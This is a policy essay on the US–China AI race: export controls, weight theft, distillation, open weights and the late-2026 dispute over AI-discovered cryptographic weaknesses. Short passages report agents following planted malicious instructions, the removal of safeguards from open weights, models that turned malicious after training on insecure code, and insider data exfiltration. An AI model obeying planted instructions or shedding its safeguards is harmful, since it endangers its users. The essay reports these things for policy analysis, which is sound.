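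The exemption for recommendation systems, which choose videos or products for users, may be harder to police. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats these systems as a smaller threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, and an inspector would need to see what the customer was running to tell the two uses apart.

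CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range that mostly reflects how little was known. In a joint statement on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six cases involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. The charges show that smuggling is a big business, but not what share of the smuggled chips investigators missed.

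### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have reduced China's supply of chips. Huawei can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which helps explain why it makes so few AI chips. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. He has an interest in better access to chips, but Chinese companies are also willing to pay for foreign data centres, which supports his claim.

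The effect of the controls on Chinese models is less certain. These models are usually only months behind American ones, a small gap for developers with so much less compute. The controls may not matter much, or China might be level or ahead without them. Measurements of the gap can't show which is true, because they all began after the first controls did. Chinese developers also trained many of these models on chips they bought before a ban, rented abroad or smuggled in, so the models' performance is better evidence about leaky controls than about strict ones.

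Even leaky chip controls probably matter more as research and running AI agents require more chips. A laboratory can sometimes make up for a shortage with a clever training method, but it still needs many chips to serve a hundred million customers.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. He told a podcaster that conceding it was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). On this view, withholding chips makes China more self-sufficient. Huawei makes every sale in China that Nvidia can't, and can spend the money on better chips. Chinese programmers also get used to Huawei's software, and Washington loses the option of cutting off supplies in a crisis. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, found that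 Chinese-made chips already dominated the home market when the first H200s arrived in August.

This argument is right about demand. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy worse chips from domestic suppliers, and gave the Chinese government a reason to pay for factories. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine used to make the most advanced chips. It hadn't yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

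But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the 2022 export controls, and it went on restricting imports after Washington allowed H200 sales. Selling China more chips wouldn't necessarily keep it dependent. Huawei is also limited mainly by how many chips it can make, not by demand, so controls on chipmaking equipment can hold it back even while controls on chips bring it customers. The controls look most useful if superintelligence arrives within a few years. If it takes fifteen, China may have its own supply chain by then, partly because of the controls.

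### Stealing the weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would need far fewer chips. A laboratory may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and more on failed experiments beforehand, to produce a file that can be copied. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is one terabyte, and a thief could copy it over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection in a little over two hours.

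Someone who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model and methods to improve it, but producing the weights takes most of the money and nearly all the time. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, such as its refusal to help with cyberattacks.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing staff to bugging its hardware, and defines five levels of security:

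| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Superintelligence would be a rival state's highest priority, so a laboratory building it would need RAND's security level 5. RAND thought reaching that level would take years of work and government help. The laboratories have described more modest goals. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections that aimed to stop most criminals and company spies, but explicitly not sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's framework that year recommended RAND's level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

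Anthropic's protections included a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. At ten megabits a second, copying a terabyte would take more than nine days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing. Such limits also slow down honest engineers. Stronger measures, such as isolated networks and background checks for everyone with access, would slow them further and deter some recruits.

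Insiders can get around technical barriers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while involved with Chinese companies. Ding pasted material into a notes program on a work laptop, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described how to build and run AI infrastructure and didn't include a model's weights, but a similar security gap could expose those too.

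American export law offers little extra protection. Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule abolished the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of advanced models. Laboratories therefore still do most of the work of protecting technology that governments increasingly treat as a strategic weapon.

### Distillation

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It might ask for full solutions to programming problems and then train on every step. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when companies do it with a competitor's model against its terms of service.

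The most detailed public accusation came from Anthropic in February 2026. The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the developers partly from internet addresses and account details. When it released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

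Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. Its numbers are still believable, but they don't show how much the copying helped. In January 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples produced mostly by its own R1 model. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be 16 times that number, but DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 would be less than a fifth of it, so Claude is unlikely to be the source of most of DeepSeek's progress.

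DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Distillation is hard to prove because the internet now contains so much AI-generated text. A Chinese model that calls itself ChatGPT, for example, may have learned to do so from a public forum.

Laboratories can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. But resellers can open new accounts, and hidden reasoning makes a model less useful to customers who want to check its work. Keeping the model private would work better, but the laboratory would lose its income.

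### Controlling where researchers go

Customs checks can't stop researchers from carrying methods abroad in their heads, so some governments screen foreign students and researchers. Since 2020 the United States has barred graduate students and researchers from China who have ties to organisations that support the Chinese military. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to pass a security check before they apply for a visa. In May 2025 the US secretary of state promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but a few months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them.

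China restricts foreign travel by some of its AI experts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained by American authorities. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand over their passports. These limits may keep knowledge in the country, but they also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and give ambitious students a reason to leave before they learn anything secret.

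The United States has more to lose from keeping people out. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had come from China to study or work, while 37% were American. Suspicion can drive such people away even if no rule forces them out. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a federal campaign against Chinese economic espionage and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country.

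An earlier attempt to keep a scientist's knowledge from a rival failed badly. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military in the Second World War. In 1950 the government accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. It then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him leave for China. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called the government's treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done. Qian went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

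### China's controls

China's best means of retaliation is its control over minerals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. In October China added five more metals and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign products that use American chip technology.

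Beijing suspended the October controls after a trade deal and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American affiliates rule is due to return the same day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The April licences, which cover the dysprosium and terbium needed for the strongest magnets, are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

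China has a similar arrangement for gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024 and has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027. But it still forbids sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it restricted the export of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It restricts the export of rare-earth processing methods too, so that other countries can't easily build their own refineries. These controls have the same weakness as American ones. Every shortage gives foreign governments a reason to pay for new mines and refineries, although those take years to open.

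### 600,000 chips in a warehouse

China's limits on imports of Nvidia chips show most clearly how a measure can hurt the country that imposes it. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, and Washington had approved sales to ten of those companies, but several of the largest had received only about 10,000 chips each.

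The stored chips could do the work of roughly 250,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, judging by their speed on 8-bit numbers. Huxiu cites an estimate that DeepSeek will have the equivalent of fewer than 50,000 B300s at the end of the year, so the stockpile could supply five more laboratories of DeepSeek's size. Meanwhile, the shortage was raising prices for companies on the mainland. One seller's quote for a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in the year to late October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

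Beijing has a reason to accept this. If Alibaba and Tencent could buy all the H200s they wanted, they would order fewer chips from Huawei, and a future American president could cut them off again. The policy makes sense if China expects a long competition in which its own chip industry will matter most. If superintelligence is only two or three years away, China is leaving a large part of its computing power in storage when it would be most useful.

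## When does security justify closing research and models?

Nobody can recall a method or a set of model weights after publication, whereas Beijing could release its stored chips at any time. Secrecy is easiest to justify when a result would help attackers at once and defenders need time to prepare. It is hardest to justify for research on keeping AI under control, because a country usually benefits if its rivals use it too. Most AI research lies in between, and physicists and cryptographers have faced similar choices.

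### Fission, 1939 to 1946

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard suggested that nuclear scientists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He had already thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. Leading British physicists considered his scheme for a chain reaction unworkable and disliked scientific secrecy.

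Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts how Szilard tried again in 1939, after the discovery of fission, to persuade physicists to delay publication. His group at Columbia University and a French team under Frédéric Joliot had separately found that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which might split more atoms. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, thought publication was a moral duty but reluctantly agreed to wait. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, but Joliot refused. His team doubted that every laboratory would keep such a pact, and feared losing credit and research money to those that broke it. The French had also read a mistaken press report that Americans had already announced the same discovery.

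The plan failed because a single French laboratory had a reason to publish. On 22 April it published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments, which began supporting nuclear research.

American physicists succeeded in restricting publication of fission research in 1940, as German troops were overrunning France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission, which a committee of scientists reviewed before publication. Participation was voluntary, according to the official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. *Physical Review* printed its withheld papers in 1946, APS News (2024)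 reports.

Withholding one measurement may have been especially valuable. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured this wrongly later in 1940 and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians argue that the Germans also rejected purer carbon because of its cost. The secrecy also affected friendly scientists, as British physicists continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

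The silence in Western journals alerted Georgy Flyorov, who wrote to Stalin in April 1942. But Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American projects since shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. American secrecy kept a useful fact from Germany, but it didn't hide the existence of a bomb project from the Soviet Union.

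### Cryptography in the 1970s and the rule of 1985

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had almost no academic competition until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published public-key cryptography, a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' professional association in a letter that publishing or presenting such work might break arms-export law. Stanford's lawyer thought the research was legal but worried about the risk to students. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers while they stood beside him.

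In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months, after protests. The NSA's director then sought a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency, which could request changes but not order them. Davida was a member of the group and dissented.

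Public-key cryptography made secure shopping and banking on the internet possible. British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas several years before American researchers did, but kept them secret until 1997. The secrecy didn't stop outsiders from finding the same mathematics, and the public benefited from the outsiders' work instead.

Secrecy about an attack worked better. In 1974 IBM researchers found a powerful method of breaking ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA already knew. IBM designed a new American encryption standard to resist the method and, at the NSA's request, kept the reasons secret. Academics did not publish the method until 1990, so for about 16 years the American standard was protected against an attack that other countries' ciphers might not have resisted. But because nobody would explain the design, outsiders suspected for much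 of that time that the NSA had weakened the standard.

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set the policy that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that if national security required control, the government should classify the work. The directive followed a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that universities accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union was obtaining. The study argued that the United States would be safer by staying ahead than by hiding its research.

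The directive requires officials either to classify a project, with the expense and inconvenience that involves, or to leave it alone. They shouldn't pressure scientists to keep quiet about unclassified work. However, the directive applies to federally funded research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish, and explicitly excludes companies' proprietary research. That exclusion mattered little when universities led computer science, but it now covers most work at the frontier of AI.

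The government also has limited power to classify what companies discover for themselves, because the usual rules cover only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because American law treats their design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define the dangerous part of a technology that millions of people already use.

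### Bostrom on openness

The best-known analysis of this choice for AI is Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argued that openness can have quite different effects depending on whether it concerns source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals.

He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term. More people can use a published idea because sharing it costs almost nothing, and companies still have reasons to innovate, such as attracting researchers who want to publish.

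He thought the long-term effects were much harder to judge. Openness about science and code would probably speed up AI and make it harder for a small group to monopolise. But it would also leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrived. Suppose a safety test takes four months. A laboratory six months ahead can run the test and still finish first, but if published methods have cut its lead to two months, it has to choose between running the test and finishing first.

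Bostrom's answer depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today might gain from faster progress, because AI could cure diseases before they die. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a long delay to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Openness about safety measures and goals seems good to him on either view, because it could make everyone's systems safer and help developers trust each other.

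Since 2017, frontier AI has come to need so much compute that publishing a method no longer lets every reader catch up with its author. Openness about methods therefore tightens the race between the United States and China less than Bostrom's argument suggests, though it could tighten the race between American companies more.

### What laboratories hold back

AI companies used to publish much more. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that seems very weak today, because it worried people might use it to write fake news. It released smaller versions first, then the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety.

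Others made similar choices. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. It does publish a lot of safety research. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. These policies protect profits as well as the public, and outsiders usually can't tell which was the main reason for withholding a paper.

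Laboratories can also limit who uses a finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially give only trusted testers its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is a useful compromise because the company can learn how testers use the dangerous abilities. It can also withdraw access if something goes wrong, which it could not do after publishing the model's weights.

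### Should anyone publish weights that a rival can download?

Open-weight models have advantages for security. Independent researchers can look inside them, retrain them and repeat each other's experiments. Companies and hospitals can run them without sending data to a supplier that might cut them off. In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that models are small enough to steal, so a closed American model would probably reach the Chinese government anyway, while small companies and universities would have to do without it.

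That argument is weaker for a laboratory that takes security seriously, because theft is neither certain nor immediate. Publication gives every rival the weights on the first day, with no risk that a spy was caught or that the file is a trap. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an old version of Meta's open Llama model for military use. Meta replied that its terms forbade this and that the model was outdated. The terms evidently didn't prevent the use, but the point about the model's age is fair.

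The security case for closing a model depends on how much better it is than what the rival already has. If the best Chinese models are six months behind, an American model from a year ago would give Chinese laboratories little that they lack, though they might still learn something from its design. Releasing the newest American model could remove the whole gap in a day. A rule based on this comparison would let companies publish many useful models after a delay.

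It wouldn't deal with criminals or terrorists, who may have no good model of their own. To judge that risk, a company has to test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one for dangerous work in biology and hacking, and concluded that it did not reach the company's "high" risk level. A test like this can be wrong, and a company can't undo the release if it is. But it is more informative than testing only the version the company intends to publish.

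American policy has favoured open models at home. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the Biden administration to monitor open weights rather than restrict them, because it found too little evidence to justify limits. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled the weights of advanced closed models, exempted published weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then called for "leading open models founded on American values". The administration wanted foreign companies and universities to build on American technology, because a popular open model can become a standard.

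American governments have been much less welcoming to Chinese models. Texas and several other states banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, as did some federal agencies. A bill introduced that June would bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Private companies could still use Chinese weights, and many did. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

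These bans often combine the risks of using DeepSeek's app with those of using its model weights. The app sends users' data to servers in China, but a company that runs the published weights on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing. The weights could still contain hidden flaws or political bias. In September 2025 CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Its testers could study the model closely because the weights were public.

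**China** has mostly encouraged openness. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 called for a stronger open-source community, which helps Chinese companies win foreign users and share scarce compute. The clearest moves to close models that year came from companies. Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but withheld the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max. If Beijing decided that Chinese models were too valuable to give away, it could add them to the export-control list that already covers recommendation algorithms. American companies that depend on free Chinese models could keep the weights they had but would need replacements for future versions.

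### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The widely used RSA system, for example, depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A large quantum computer could solve such problems, so the US standards body, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. AI has made the change more urgent by finding weaknesses without a quantum computer.

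At first, the laboratories published their findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had learned to find such weaknesses at an ideal time, because the world was still choosing new standards and could test them properly.

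*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. In mid-November OpenAI's research chief reportedly told staff to stop using the company's AI on such problems, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

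On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a quantum attack against the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The attack was theoretical, and outside cryptographers didn't consider it a threat to systems in use. But two days later the government revealed that companies had also made private discoveries, and many people confused these with the published attack.

The official warnings were hard to interpret. In a statement with two other agencies on 2 December, the NSA said that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out that the NSA called them a "significant threat" in a notice it issued alone that day. Neither the statement nor the notice named an algorithm.

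The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the story relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but couldn't establish whether every laboratory had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the unfinished work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

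In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the findings didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and they wouldn't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

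The statement didn't mention a pause. The companies defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities, arguing that defenders need early warning and that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. They also promised to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and Turing Award winner whose work the companies cited, had made the main argument against a pause the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports withholding details while people repair the affected systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company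 that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have their own reasons to oppose limits, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

The argument for a pause is that spies could copy each advance towards a working attack if a laboratory's security is poor. An American pause could keep the United States from helping Chinese researchers in this way, though it wouldn't stop them from discovering the attack themselves. The risk of theft might justify moving the research to a more secure place for a few months. It wouldn't justify an indefinite halt, because the government would then know less about a danger that continued to grow.

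AISI's tests put Chinese models four to seven months behind in hacking. If code-breaking follows a similar pattern, Chinese laboratories could make the same discoveries during the first half of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish protecting themselves. This comparison is rough because the gap may be different in mathematics, and a full attack may need more chips than China can spare. But the discoveries are unlikely to stay secret long enough to protect banks and governments that take five years to change their encryption.

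Changing encryption won't protect messages that have already been recorded. A spy who recorded encrypted messages in 2026 could read them after learning of an attack on the old encryption. This is a good reason to keep the details of the attack private for some time, even after most systems have switched to new encryption.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy in the December case has already caused some of the usual problems. Because officials didn't say which systems were affected, experts had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their conflicting views. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system, were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the widely used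 RSA-2048 was safe. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell below $52,000 and then to about $43,300.

The secret also leaked through the government's advice. Filippo Valsorda, a respected programmer, compared the algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that the hidden attack might work on common elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Chinese analysts can read the same document. Officials couldn't avoid this entirely, because attackers can use any list of what to replace to decide where to look. But they could have reduced the confusion by issuing one consistent assessment.

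Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption without enough planning, which could take important services offline. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to spy on others. There is no public evidence that it did. But the agency both breaks codes and advises people on how to protect themselves, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a request for silence is meant to help it spy or to protect people.

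**Less scrutiny** makes mistakes more likely. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run a published attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Subtler results need experts, even when the proof comes with computer-checkable code, because somebody has to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think. Only the laboratories and a few officials can check the withheld findings. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the laboratories haven't made clear whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only reduce their safety margin.

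**Safety research** suffers in a similar way. In 2025 researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They found this first in an OpenAI model and then in an open-weight Qwen model. Other groups used open models to investigate the cause, which required access to the weights. If every capable model were closed, this work would depend on the cooperation of companies whose products it might show to be unsafe.

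Secrecy concentrates power among the people who know the secrets. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realises, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but thinks it looks sensible. The checks may well have prevented harm, but Congress and the courts can't judge how officials use a power they don't know about, and a company can't easily challenge a decision when the reasons are secret. The same lack of oversight would be far more dangerous with a superintelligent system.

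**Suspicion abroad** is the drawback of secrecy most likely to affect a race. Foreign officials who hear that American laboratories have secret code-breaking tools will wonder what else those laboratories have. They may respond by hiding more of their own research, and uncertainty about a rival's progress can lead to war. The United States could tell China that a class of encryption needs replacing without explaining how to break it. China would learn little more than it could from the public warning, and the conversation would be a modest test of the new AI dialogue.

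### A safety method, an efficiency gain and a new attack

These costs and benefits vary with what a laboratory has discovered.

| Discovery | If the laboratory publishes it | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| A way to detect when a model is deceiving its makers | Rivals' systems may become safer too | Publish |
| A training method that needs a third of the compute | Rivals can do more with the chips they have | Delay if the gain is large and rivals are unlikely to find it soon |
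| An attack on encryption in use | Attackers can use it before defenders have replaced their systems | Warn defenders, allow time for repairs, then publish |

Even publishing a safety method could backfire, as the invented race between Norland and Sarvia shows. When each country would lose 120 in a disaster, both held back and got 0. Suppose Norland publishes a method that halves every risk of disaster. Racing alone now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 3.5, so each country has a reason to race. If both do, each has an expected value of −12, which leaves them worse off than when they held back, even though the method made AI safer.

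If a disaster means a loss of only 50, the two countries were already racing, and the same method raises each country's expected result from −10 to −5. Today's laboratories are much closer to this second case, since fear of disaster isn't stopping them from building more capable models, so they should usually publish safety methods. An exception is a method that also makes models much more capable, which they should treat partly as an efficiency gain.

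Suppose American laboratories have nine times China's compute and find an efficiency gain that gives them the same result with a third as much. Keeping it secret raises their effective advantage to 27 times, while publishing it lets China use it too and leaves the advantage at nine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a threefold gain is about a year's normal progress in methods, so publication could help China substantially.

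But American companies would have to hide the method from each other as well as from China, and each might waste chips rediscovering it. They have also benefited from methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot published, and Chinese laboratories might stop sharing if Americans never did. Most small improvements probably aren't worth hiding, but a method that could start rapid, automated AI research would be worth hiding at least until its owners had tested it and secured their systems.

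The value of hiding an attack depends on how soon others will find it. If a rival has a 5% chance of finding it each month, it has a 30% chance of finding it within seven months and an 84% chance within three years. A short delay can therefore protect people who act quickly, but a long one mostly gives false reassurance. It helps to set a date for publication, or at least for an independent review. Breit told journal editors in 1940 that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, but Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said when, or whether, they will publish their findings.
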